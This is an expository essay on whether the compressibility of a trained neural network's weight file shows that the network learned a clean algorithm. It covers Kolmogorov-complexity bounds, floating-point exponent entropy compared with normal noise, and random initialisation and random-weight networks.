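# Whether compressible weights show that a neural network has learned a clean algorithm

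## The argument from compressible weights to a simple algorithm

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers, adds the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. A small research network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. The architecture, meaning the number of units and the connections between them, normally stays fixed during training while the weights change. The weights start at random values (the initialisation), and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training examples. After training, whatever the network has learned is stored in a long file of numbers, usually of 16 or 32 bits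 each.

A person can learn almost nothing from reading a network's file of weights. One proposal is to measure how well the file compresses. The reasoning is that if the network has found a simple algorithm, its weights should contain repetition and pattern, which would make the file compress well. Compressibility would then be evidence of what the network learned, and it would be easy to get because nobody would have to guess the algorithm first.

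A compressor is a program that rewrites a file in fewer bits, and a decompressor reverses the process. ZIP, for example, replaces a repeated run of bytes with a pointer to an earlier occurrence and gives frequent symbols shorter codes than rare ones. This is lossless compression, which means the original can be restored exactly. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a ratio of 66% means the file is about a third smaller, and a lower ratio means the weights are more compressible. Lossy compression changes the weights but keeps the network's loss or accuracy within a stated tolerance. For example, pruning sets weights to zero after training, usually starting with the smallest, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Training can also push the weights towards small, few or imprecise values, which is called regularisation. The most common kind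 is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, is the theoretical ideal behind all compressors. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with the digits of π. They look random, but a short program prints them, so the complexity of the first n bits grows only like the logarithm of n. Changing the programming language shifts the complexity of every object by at most a fixed constant. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A real compressor gives only an upper bound, and the true complexity may be far lower. Grünwald and Vitányi also show, by counting the possible short descriptions, that fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length has a description more than k bits shorter than itself, so random strings hardly ever compress.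 Description length, the practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits an object takes under a chosen code, such as ZIP or a code designed for neural networks.

Functions also have a Kolmogorov complexity, which *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines as the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A simple function is an input-output mapping that some short program computes, and that program need not resemble what happens inside the network. "Clean algorithm" is a stronger notion. It means a procedure that the network itself carries out, made of few reusable steps, which a person can state briefly and confirm by intervening on the network.

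Two networks can compute the same simple function even if only one of them has a clean algorithm. For example, a one-line program can compute addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. One network might compute it by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles, as some trained networks do. Another might store all 12,769 answers.

### The hypothesis and the steps

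The argument draws its appeal from a broader idea about why neural networks work. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a LessWrong essay, proposes that training succeeds because it amounts to a feasible search for simple programs that explain the data. The essay uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs, not just anything that runs on a computer, as every network does. It compares a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights to the configuration. Every configuration of such a chip takes up the same number of bits, however simple the circuit, and every weight file for a given architecture likewise has the same raw size. If the simplicity of what the network learned shows up anywhere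 in the file, it must therefore be in the compressed size.

Part of the support comes from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the essay describes. They trained an image classifier on real labels and then trained the same architecture, with the same settings, on random ones. Both networks fitted their training labels, but only the one trained on real labels did well on new images. On the program-synthesis reading, a short program explains the real labels, while the network can fit random labels only by building a lookup table. If the compression argument is right, the first network's weights should compress better than the second's.

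A theorem supports part of this argument. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) define a small programming language with whole-number variables, additions, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops. They show how to translate any program in it into a network whose units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each ordinary statement becomes one or two layers, and a loop becomes a block of layers repeated B + 1 times, where B is an upper bound on the program's variables. They then choose a code for describing networks that writes the weights in binary and has a special symbol for "repeat this passage k times".

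Under that code, the network for a program with L statements and V variables has a description length of at most a constant times L³V² log₂ B. This bound is the product of three quantities: at most 8L distinct layers, on the order of L²V² weights per layer, and about log₂ B symbols per weight. The paper's main example tests whether a number up to N is prime, using 11 statements, 9 variables and B equal to N². The network is very large. For N = 100, the three nested loops repeat the innermost block about a trillion times. The description stays short because each loop adds only one repeat symbol and a number.

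Chatterjee and Sudijono also show why the shortest description matters. The number of networks with a description of at most s symbols grows at most exponentially in s. A network that differs from the true program on at least a fraction ε of inputs matches n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Once n is large compared with s/ε, it is very unlikely that any such network fits all the examples, so the shortest network that does fit them is very probably right on all but a fraction ε of new inputs. For prime numbers, the expected error falls in proportion to (ln N)/n.

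Put together, the case runs as follows. Real tasks have short programs behind them. Networks with short descriptions can carry out those programs, training has some preference for simple solutions, and a good compressor will register the result. So when the weights compress well, the network has probably learned a simple algorithm. At least five separate claims are at work here:

1. Some setting of the weights that computes a given simple function is compressible.
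2. Training finds such a setting, and not an incompressible one that computes the same function.
3. The compressor in use detects the structure.
4. Compressible weights imply that the network computes a simple function.
5. A network that computes a simple function does so by a clean algorithm.

The first three steps lead from a clean algorithm to compressible weights. (A network with a clean algorithm computes a simple function, since a brief statement of the procedure is close to being a short program.) If one of these steps fails, a network can have a clean algorithm even though its weights look like noise. The last two steps lead back from compressible weights to a clean algorithm, so if one of them fails, weights can compress even though the network has no clean algorithm. Compressibility would still be some evidence of a clean algorithm if networks with clean algorithms usually compressed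 better than others, but experiments would have to show whether they do.

The theorem proves that compressible weights exist for programs in that language, given a large enough architecture. It does not support the claim about training. Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find the shortest network other than brute-force search, and they state that their theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient methods. The program-synthesis essay also acknowledges this gap. Program length is not part of the loss that training reduces, so a preference for short programs would have to arise indirectly, and the essay acknowledges that the evidence so far does not establish a consistent one.

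### What a compressed size proves

The inference from compressible weights to a simple function does hold, and the proof is short. Fix the architecture. Let w be the weight file, C(w) its losslessly compressed version, and f the function that the network computes, with all arithmetic at a stated precision so that the same input always gives the same output. Now write a program that contains the decompressor, the code for running the architecture, and C(w) as data. Given an input, this program decompresses the weights, runs the network and prints its output. It computes f, so the shortest program for f cannot be longer than this one:

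K(f) ≤ |C(w)| + c

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, |C(w)| is the size of the compressed file in bits, and c is the combined length of the decompressor and the code that runs the network. The constant c depends on the compressor and the architecture but not on the weights. If the compression is lossy, the bound applies to the function that the altered weights compute, which may differ from f on some inputs even if the average loss barely changes.

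For small networks, the constant can outweigh everything else. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) makes the general point that such constants can be arbitrarily large in practice and make estimates for short strings unstable. A decompressor and a program for running a transformer, the architecture behind language models, may well take more bits than the weights of a toy network.

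For large networks, the compressed weights are still too big to imply a simple algorithm. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 GB. Compressing them to 66% of that size leaves a little over 10.5 GB, and the proof then guarantees only that some program of about that size computes what the network computes, which nobody doubted. A 10.5 GB file can hold a verbatim table of a billion questions and answers at ten bytes a pair, so the bound is consistent with both a model that reasons and one that looks everything up.

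The inequality uses the absolute compressed size, so a network with a worse compression ratio can have a tighter bound. A network with 100,000 16-bit weights takes 200 KB. Even if it compresses only to 90%, the remaining 180 KB give a bound more than 50,000 times tighter than the one for the large model at 66%. The ratio is also easy to manipulate. Doubling a network's size by adding units whose weights are all zero leaves its function unchanged and adds almost nothing to the compressed file, but roughly halves the ratio.

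Modular addition allows a rough calculation of how small the compressed file must be for the bound to be informative. A table with 12,769 entries, each a number from 0 to 112, takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 KB, and by the counting argument almost every such table has a complexity close to that. A compressed size can therefore show that the network's function is simpler than a typical table only if it is under 11 KB, including the constant. For a network of 200,000 16-bit weights, which takes 400 KB, that is less than 3% of the original size.

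Even a bound this tight would concern only the function. It would not show that the network uses a clean algorithm, since the network could store every answer to an addition that a one-line program could compute, as in the case already described. The program-synthesis essay makes the same distinction: "The program is not just the function; it is the underlying mechanism." Chatterjee and Sudijono translate programs into networks but not the reverse, and they expect the shortest network to sometimes differ a good deal from the program that produced the data. For example, if every number in the training sample happened to be composite, the shortest network would output "not prime" for any input without testing whether it was prime.

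The essay offers a reply to those who look inside a network and find only a mess. It borrows a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games, by probing and disabling single transistors. They would not recover the program the chip is running. A network's program might likewise exist at a level of organisation that present tools miss. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to have shown that there is no program, but it gives no positive reason to believe in one. A procedure that nobody has located also cannot pass the intervention test required of a clean algorithm.

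### Why the converse fails

An upper bound is silent about files that stay large. A network can compute a very simple function with weights that no compressor will shrink, and the smallest kind of network is enough to show it. Take one input x, one layer of hidden units, and the S-shaped curve tanh. The output is

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

where bᵢ and cᵢ are the incoming weight and bias of unit i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and d is a constant. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies exactly these networks and asks when one of them could do the same job with fewer units. The plainest case is an outgoing weight of zero. Such a unit contributes nothing to the output, whatever its incoming weights are.

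Suppose a million units of this kind are added, with the incoming weight and bias of each drawn at random from 65,536 equally spaced values. Each value takes 16 bits to store, so the weight file gains 32 million random bits, or 4 MB, while the network computes the same function as before. The probability that those bits can be produced by any program more than 20 bits shorter than the bits themselves is below one in a million. A better compressor would not help, because the file really does contain this information, even though it has no effect on the function. Pruning by size does not reliably help either, because the useless incoming weights may be large, and a procedure that removes the smallest weights first could well start with the useful ones.

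Duplicate units have a similar effect. Farrugia-Roberts notes that two units with the same incoming weight and bias can merge into one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. Conversely, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can split into two with outgoing weights r and 1 − r, where the digits of r can be arbitrarily random.

Someone who knows what to look for can remove this material before compressing. Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast procedure that removes every superfluous unit from a network of this form without changing its function. (The paper calls this lossless compression because the function stays the same, but the original weights are lost, so in the terms used here it is lossy compression with a tolerance of zero.) The procedure needs exact zeros and exact duplicates, though, and the weight settings that contain them are a vanishingly small part of all possible settings. The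 paper allows that training might favour such settings, but a trained network is more likely to have units that are nearly superfluous. Deciding whether a network lies within a given distance of one that needs only a given number of units is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. Good approximations may still exist for the networks that matter in practice.

In the other example, the compressor misses a simple rule. The 2×2 matrix with 0.809017 and −0.587785 in its first row and 0.587785 and 0.809017 in its second rotates the plane by 36 degrees, because its entries are built from the cosine and sine of that angle. Anyone who knows this can replace the four decimals with the number 36, which fits in a single byte. ZIP can at best make use of the fact that two strings of digits occur twice. It can't detect that the squares of the two numbers add up to 1,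 or that both numbers follow from one angle.

The loss is only a few bytes for a single matrix, but it grows with the network. Suppose a layer consists of a thousand such blocks, which rotate by 1 radian, 2 radians, 3 radians and so on. A one-line program can generate all 4,000 numbers exactly, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But to ZIP, every block contains new digits, much like a file of the digits of π. Unlike the bits in the unused units, which no description could shorten, these numbers have a short description that ZIP fails to find.

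A trained network would probably have both problems at once. Training would probably settle near an exact rotation, with entries such as 0.8093 and 0.5871, and lossless compression would have to preserve the noise in the final digits. Lossy compression could replace the block with a perfect rotation if that didn't raise the loss too much, but only if someone had included rotations among the patterns the compressor tries. They would most likely have done so because they already suspected that the network was using rotations. The good compression ratio would then depend partly on a guess about the algorithm.

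## What the number format contributes when a language model is zipped

The easiest version of the compression test is to zip a trained language model's weight file and measure how much it shrinks, which requires no guess about rotations or anything else inside the network. The file often shrinks by a fifth to a third. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a forum post on interpretability, discusses the puzzle this raises. If understanding a system means compressing it, a ZIP file of the weights should count as understanding, but nobody learns anything about a network by zipping it.

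One commenter, apparently named John, suspected that most of the saving has "kinda boring reasons". Trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the standard computer format for numbers wastes space on such values. Someone asked whether this could be verified, and the suggested test was to zip some trained weights, zip random normal numbers of the same shape, and compare the compression ratios. Most of that comparison needs only a short calculation.

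### How a weight uses its bits

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that gives its order of magnitude as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its digits. For example, −0.15625 equals −1.25 × 2⁻³, so the exponent field holds 124 (−3 plus an offset of 127, which avoids negative values) and the mantissa holds the .25. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has the same sign and exponent fields but only 7 mantissa bits.

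Eight exponent bits can distinguish 256 values and cover magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. Weights use very little of that range. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a compressor for weight files, reports that only about 40 of the 256 values occurred in the language models it examined, and that the 12 most common covered almost 99.9% of the weights. The sign and mantissa can hardly be compressed. Positive and negative weights are about equally common, so the sign is unpredictable. The mantissa gives a weight's position between one power of two and the next. Weights spread fairly evenly over such a short interval, so all mantissa values are about equally common.

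### The ratio for pure noise

The number of bits the exponent actually needs is its entropy. An ideal code gives a value that occurs with probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy is the average length of those codewords. Suppose a program draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The exponent then depends only on the band in which the weight's magnitude falls:

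| Magnitude of the weight | Share of weights | Average codeword (bits) | Contribution to the entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4.6% | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.6% | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.0% | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 2.5% | 5.3 | 0.13 |
| below 1/32 (all smaller bands) | 2.5% | 7.3 | 0.18 |

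The last column adds up to about 2.54 bits. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.545 bits for the same case. A more general theorem in *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the exponent entropy of normal-like weights between 1.6 and 2.67 bits.

Real weights are much smaller than this, with typical magnitudes around 0.01, but scale hardly affects the entropy of the exponents. Halving every weight lowers every exponent by one, so the fraction of weights sharing each exponent stays the same. Scaling by a factor that is not a power of two changes these fractions, because some weights cross a power of two and others don't. Zhu and colleagues prove that, rounding aside, this can change the entropy by at most one bit, and for normally distributed weights the change is far smaller. With a standard deviation of √2, which is halfway between 1 and 2 on a log scale, the same sum again gives 2.54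 bits.

A BF16 weight drawn at random therefore needs 1 bit for its sign, 7 for its mantissa and about 2.5 for its exponent, or 10.5 bits out of 16, a compression ratio of 66%. In FP32 the mantissa takes 23 bits, which brings the total to 26.5 out of 32, or 83%. Mantissas are not perfectly even, because smaller values within a band are slightly more common than larger ones, but Zhu and colleagues calculate that a code exploiting this would save only another 0.08 bits per weight. The weights compress this much even though they are random and contain no learned algorithm.

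Exponents cluster in normal noise before any optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, has run: the 12 most common exponents also cover 99.9% of the values. Tiny weights are rare because each band is half as wide as the one above it and so, near zero, catches half as many weights. The calculation therefore casts doubt on two explanations of the clustering. Hershcovitch and colleagues suggest that optimisers keep weights from becoming extremely small, and Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *NeuralZip* that the optimiser causes the clustering. Training and the choice of starting distribution may still change the details.

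### Trained networks beside the noise

The same calculation works for any format with enough exponent bits to cover the common bands. FP16 is an older 16-bit format with a shorter exponent and a longer mantissa than BF16, and FP8 stores each weight in a single byte. The table compares the calculated ratios with measurements on trained networks, excluding those whose weights had been rounded before they were stored.

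| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Normal noise, calculated | Trained networks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 83.0% | 83.0–83.3% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 84.7% | 84.4–84.8% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 65.9% | 66.3–67.4% |
| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 | 81.8% | 81–83% |

The first three rows of measurements come from Hershcovitch and colleagues, who tested language, speech and video models. Their BF16 figures range from 66.3% for Mistral to 67.4% for BLOOM. *NeuZip* (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024) similarly calculates an ideal ratio of just under 67% for Llama-3 8B, and *ZipServ* (2026) reports about 66% for models from three developers.

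The FP8 range has two sources. Finn measured about 6.5 bits of entropy per 8-bit weight in *In search of wasted bits*, a blog post from a company that runs open-weight models. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, report 82.9% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model in FP8 and 66.7% for a smaller model in BF16. Their paper is inconsistent, giving 62% for BF16 in the abstract and 55 to 70% for FP8 in the text. The figures used here are calculated from the file sizes in their results table, which also fit the noise calculation.

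*ZipServ* reports between 2.57 and 2.74 bits of entropy for the exponent alone. Zhu and colleagues report between 2.58 and 2.70 bits in the largest parts of one 8-billion-weight model, and *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports about 2.6. These figures are all slightly above the 2.545 bits for normally distributed noise, so the exponents of trained weights compress a little worse than those of random numbers.

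The excess has two ordinary explanations. First, trained networks have more very large weights than a normal distribution would produce, and Zhu and colleagues show that noise with longer tails needs more bits, such as 2.83 for the Laplace distribution. Second, typical weight sizes differ between layers, so a single code for the whole file has to cover a wider spread of exponents. Bravo and colleagues found the largest effect of this kind in SigLIP 2 Base, an image-and-text model, where one shared code reduced the exponents to 42.6% of their original size and a separate code for each block of weights reduced them to 35.6%. These differences between layers probably explain why their whole-model exponent entropies reach 3.35 bits. A difference of one or two percentage points between two BF16 models can come entirely from how large their weights are, regardless of what the networks compute.

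The saving nearly disappears with still fewer bits per weight. Four-bit formats usually give a block of 16 or 32 weights a common scale factor, and each weight then has only two exponent bits. Heilper and Singer could not compress the 4-bit values of DeepSeek-R1. Only the scale factors shrank, by a little under half, and since they make up about a tenth of the file, the total saving was about 5%. Finn similarly estimates that about 93% of the bits in such formats are in use.

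The compressed size of a language model falls from about 26.5 bits per weight in FP32 to 10.5 in BF16, 6.5 in FP8 and roughly 4 in the 4-bit formats. The bound on the complexity of the network's function therefore gets tighter, even though the compression ratio gets worse between BF16, where it is 66%, and 4 bits. Treating the ratio as a measure of algorithmic simplicity would wrongly imply that the model becomes far more complicated when stored in 4 bits.

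### How far this answers the proposed test

Nobody seems to have published the exact test from the forum thread, which compresses a trained file and a file of random normals with the same ZIP program. Hao and colleagues came closest. They gave the Llama-3 8B architecture standard random starting weights and plotted how often each sign, exponent and mantissa value occurred. The pattern resembled that of the released model, and they concluded that their method would compress even random weights. They did not publish a compression ratio for the random version.

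As a different control, Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a trained model's weights into random order and compressed the exponents with Zstd, a general-purpose compressor that works much like ZIP. Shuffling keeps every weight but makes almost all of them connect the wrong units, which destroys any algorithm the model had learned. Yet the compression ratio changed by no more than 0.05%. For ordinary weights, their own compressor, ZipNN, only gives common exponents shorter codes and doesn't search for repeated passages. Its result therefore depends on how often each exponent occurs and not on where, apart from small differences between one part of the file and another.

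Bravo and colleagues tracked exponent entropy during the first 1,000 training steps of four kinds of network, from a simple image classifier to GPT-2, under four optimisers. If learning made the exponents more compressible, their entropy should have fallen. It stayed fairly stable with AdamW and Muon, both commonly used for language models, and rose more with Adam in three of the four networks. However, 1,000 steps is a short run, and weight decay can affect exponents over a longer one.

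The commenter's conjecture therefore looks right, at least for compressors that handle the exponents separately. ZipNN uses a Huffman code, which has to give every symbol a whole number of bits. For normal noise, such a code needs 2.58 bits per exponent instead of 2.545, which makes the BF16 ratio 66.1%, close to Mistral's 66.3%.

An ordinary ZIP program would do worse on both files. In BF16 the exponent straddles two bytes, so a program that works byte by byte processes it mixed with the sign and part of the mantissa. Zstd reduced Llama 3.1 to only 77.7% of its original size, against 68.8% once Hershcovitch and colleagues had separated out the exponents and 66.4% with their full method. A zipped model therefore has to be compared with noise compressed by the same program. Any gap between the zipped model and the calculated 66% could come from the program, so it shouldn't be read as evidence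 about the network.

Weights can have structure even if they compress no better than noise. Ten million weights in a model of eight billion could be perfectly regular, enough for a sizeable algorithm, and the ratio would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Structure that ZIP cannot detect, such as the rotation blocks described earlier, would not lower it at all. Some local order is detectable. Bravo and colleagues found that coding exponents in groups of four neighbours, rather than singly, saves between 0.016 and 0.429 bits per exponent, which is at most about 2.7% of a BF16 file. This saving could reflect something the network learned, but random weights would show the same effect if some rows of a matrix had larger weights than others.

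### Rounding and fine-tuning

An earlier format conversion can change a weight file's compression ratio far more than any of this. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so converting a BF16 weight to FP32 appends 16 zeros, which a compressor can store in almost no space. Normally distributed noise that has gone through this conversion compresses to 10.5 bits out of 32, or 33%, compared with 83% for noise drawn directly in FP32. The language model T5 was trained in a 16-bit environment and then stored in FP32, and ZipNN compresses it to 33.7%.

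Hershcovitch and colleagues call a model "clean" if somebody rounded its weights or converted them between formats after training, which left many bits at zero. This sense of the word has no connection with a clean algorithm, but the two are easy to confuse because these models have by far the best compression ratios in the survey. XLM-RoBERTa and BERT are both language models that learned by filling in missing words, and both files are in FP32. ZipNN compresses the first to 41.8% of its original size and the second to 83.0%. The gap comes from the lower half of each number. The last byte of every XLM-RoBERTa weight is zero and the byte before it shrinks to 37.5%, while the corresponding bytes in BERT don't compress at all. The same thing can happen between 16-bit formats. Llama 2 13B, in FP16, compresses to 66.6% instead of the usual 84 or 85%, probably because someone converted it from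 BF16.

Further training removes most of the extra compressibility that comes from rounded weights. *Lossless and Near-Lossless Compression for Foundation Models*, an earlier paper by Hershcovitch, Choshen and colleagues (2024), describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model with rounded weights, on the public Rotten Tomatoes dataset (fine-tuning is further training for a particular task). The model's compressed size rose from 47.0% of the original to 80.7% after one pass through the data, and to 82.5% after nine. Fine-tuning changes most weights by a tiny amount. A change of one part in 100,000 usually leaves the first 16 or so of FP32's 23 mantissa bits alone and fills the rest with unpredictable digits, so the compressed file grew even though the network had not become nearly twice as complicated. A network that had learned a clean algorithm in neatly rounded weights would lose most of its extra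 compressibility in the same way, even if the algorithm was unchanged.

Lossy compression can remove much of this noise. Hao and colleagues cut the mantissa of Llama-3 8B from 7 bits to 3, while keeping the largest weight in each block accurate. This cut the model's memory use by about half, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 9.89 to 9.93. So more than half of the mantissa bits, which no lossless compressor can shrink, have almost no effect on how well the model predicts. Removing the mantissa entirely, however, raised perplexity to 13.64.

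## What random starting weights contribute

Much of the noise in a trained weight file comes from the random starting weights. Before training, software draws each layer's weights at random, usually from a normal or uniform distribution whose spread depends on the layer's size. A common rule, Kaiming normal, uses a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a unit with n inputs, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through many layers. Units must start with different weights because two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights would receive the same updates at every step and always compute the same thing.

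Training adds changes to these starting values rather than replacing them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.0213764 and training raises it by 0.003. The result, 0.0243764, still ends in the digits of the random draw. If training raised every weight in the layer by the same 0.003, one number would describe everything the layer had learned, but the weights would be about as hard to compress as before. Large networks also have many weights that hardly affect the loss, and training barely moves those.

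Weight decay shrinks the starting values, but often slowly. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 199 for about 50,000 steps, with settings that made weight decay remove one millionth of each weight per step. At that rate, a weight changed only by weight decay would keep 95% of its starting value. Even a weight that had shrunk by half would have the same unpredictable mantissa.

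### The same weights as noise and as a seed

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. For a model with eight billion BF16 weights, an ideal exponent coder would still need about 10.5 GB to store the starting weights, but someone who has the generator and the initialisation code can recreate them from a seed of a few bytes.

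*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes random starting weights as highly complex objects that cannot be compressed. This is true if the weights are truly random, and in practice it is also true if the compressor lacks the generator that produced them. But weights drawn by a seeded generator have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can reproduce them from the seed. The same is true of the incoming weights of the useless units described earlier, if a seeded generator drew them. Finding the seed from the weights alone requires a search. Someone who suspected the right generator could try all of the about four billion possible values of a 32-bit seed.

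How well a file compresses therefore depends on what the decoder already contains. *SeedLM* (2024) compresses trained language models by cutting each weight matrix into short blocks. For each block, it searches for a seed that generates a pseudo-random matrix whose columns can be combined to approximate the block. The compressed file stores only the seeds and the coefficients, so the decoder needs the generator to rebuild the weights. In the extreme case, a decoder with a whole trained model built in could "compress" that model to a single bit. The bound on a function's complexity guards against this by including the decoder's length in its constant c.

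Counting the decoder does not rescue the argument for small experiments, though. A training script for modular addition contains the seed, the settings and a rule that generates the examples, all in a few kilobytes. On hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, it reproduces the trained weights bit for bit. Stopped earlier, it prints the weights of a network that has only memorised its training examples. The two descriptions differ by one number, the step at which to stop, so a perfect compressor would hardly distinguish the memorising network from the one that had learned to add. (For a large language model, the script would also need the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.)

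### Zeros that compute nothing, noise that computes something

A network whose weights are all zero compresses almost perfectly. ZIP shrinks a long run of zeros about a thousandfold, and the complexity estimate that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues use gives a 32-by-32 grid of zeros 1% of the score of a random grid. But the network returns the same output for every input. If it has tanh or ReLU units, training can adjust only the constants added at the output. Every hidden unit outputs zero and every outgoing weight is zero, so a small change to any single weight does not change the loss. A compression ratio is therefore uninformative unless the network's accuracy is reported with it.

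A network can perform a task with weights that training never changed. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, froze every weight of an image classifier at its random starting value and gave each one a score, which training adjusts. The network uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, say the top 30%, and treats the rest as zero. A discarded weight's score rises whenever including the weight would have moved the next unit's input in a direction that lowers the loss, so the weight can return to the selection later.

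They applied this to a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, and kept 30% of them. The resulting network correctly classified 73.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights did equally well, and the Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% with ordinary training.

This network learned only the mask, the list of which weights to keep. A list that keeps 30% of the weights takes at most 0.88 bits per weight. The table compares this with the size of the whole FP32 file under an ideal code; uncompressed, the file is 276 MB.

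| What the code has to describe | Bits per weight | Size | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and normally distributed weights | 8.8 | 76 MB | 28% |
| Mask and weights of one size with random signs | 1.2 | 10 MB | 4% |
| Mask only, because the decoder has the seed | 0.9 | 7.6 MB | 3% |

The 73.3% came from weights of one size with random signs. Normally distributed weights gave 68.0%. The choice of starting distribution thus changes the compression ratio sevenfold, although in both cases the network learned a mask of the same length. (The scale of the starting weights also affects how well ordinary trained networks can be pruned.)

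On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They explained this by the number of possible selections, which is largest when half the weights are kept. The description length of a mask can reach 1 bit per weight at 50%, but only 0.47 bits at 10%. The 7.6 MB mask is less than a tenth of the trained ResNet-34's 87 MB, but this comparison overstates the saving because trained weights can also be stored in fewer bits. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found no large loss of accuracy when they stored similar classifiers with 4 to 6 bits per weight, which would reduce ResNet-34 to between 11 and 16 MB.

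Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that when the surviving weights are trained further, a mask made for one random start works poorly with another. Rearranging the mask to fit the new network improved the results considerably. *Double-Scoring* (2026) distinguishes masks that already encode a solution from masks that only allow training to find one. The masks it produced reached nearly their final accuracy with the weights frozen, while randomly chosen masks started near chance and became competitive only after the surviving weights were trained. The length of the mask is a fair measure of what was learned only when the weights stay frozen.

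Nobody has identified a clean algorithm in these image classifiers. Zhong and Andreas come closer to one with transformers whose middle layers stay random. They train only the embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final list into a score for each possible answer. With lists of 1,024 numbers, these networks got 100% of test examples right on four tasks: addition modulo 199, looking up a value in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. With lists of 16 numbers, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of the same size reached 97.2%.

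Zhong and Andreas explain the difference as subspace selection. The trained embedding maps the inputs into a few directions in which the random layers happen to do the required computation, and a wide network has more directions to choose from. In the modular addition network, the ten most important directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained one. The embeddings formed circles, as they do in trained networks that add angles, and they judged that this network also adds angles. This evidence suggests the algorithm but does not confirm it by intervention.

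For modular addition, training determined 203,776 numbers and left 25.2 million at their random starting values, which make up 99.2% of the file. Even if the trained part compressed to nothing, the compression ratio would improve by less than one percentage point. The trained part is the fair description of what the network learned, and at 16 bits per number it takes 408 KB. A complete table of answers modulo 199 takes only 38 KB, so the size of the trained part alone doesn't rule out a lookup table.

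Other evidence can help show whether the network memorised the addition table. The network was right on number pairs it had never seen. In a separate experiment with random associations, a smaller network with frozen middle layers memorised 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. If the same rate held for modular addition, the trained layers could store about 10 KB, roughly a quarter of the table. A compressor works only on the weights, and Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting weight matrices without looking at how the network behaves on real inputs may be a fundamentally limited way to find out what it has learned.

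### Which way training moves the file size

In an informal post, *Entropy of bfloat16 During Training*, Hariri (2025) tracked BF16 weights through 50 passes over the training data for every combination of five initialisation rules and three optimisers. Sign entropy stayed at 1 bit and mantissa entropy near 7 bits throughout. Exponent entropy began around 2.5 bits and ended between 2.1 and 3.0, which corresponds to compression ratios between 63% and 69%. The final values grouped more by optimiser than by initialisation. SGD tended to lower the entropy, Adam raised it, and AdamW ended at about 2.4 to 2.6 bits.

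Hariri concludes that released language models have about 2.6 bits of exponent entropy because their developers use AdamW. But normally distributed noise has a similar exponent entropy, so AdamW may leave the exponents roughly where they began. Hariri also cites as evidence that AdamW reached similar distributions from four different initialisations. Two of these, Xavier and Kaiming, differ mainly in scale, which hardly affects exponent entropy, so the starting points were probably more alike than they seem.

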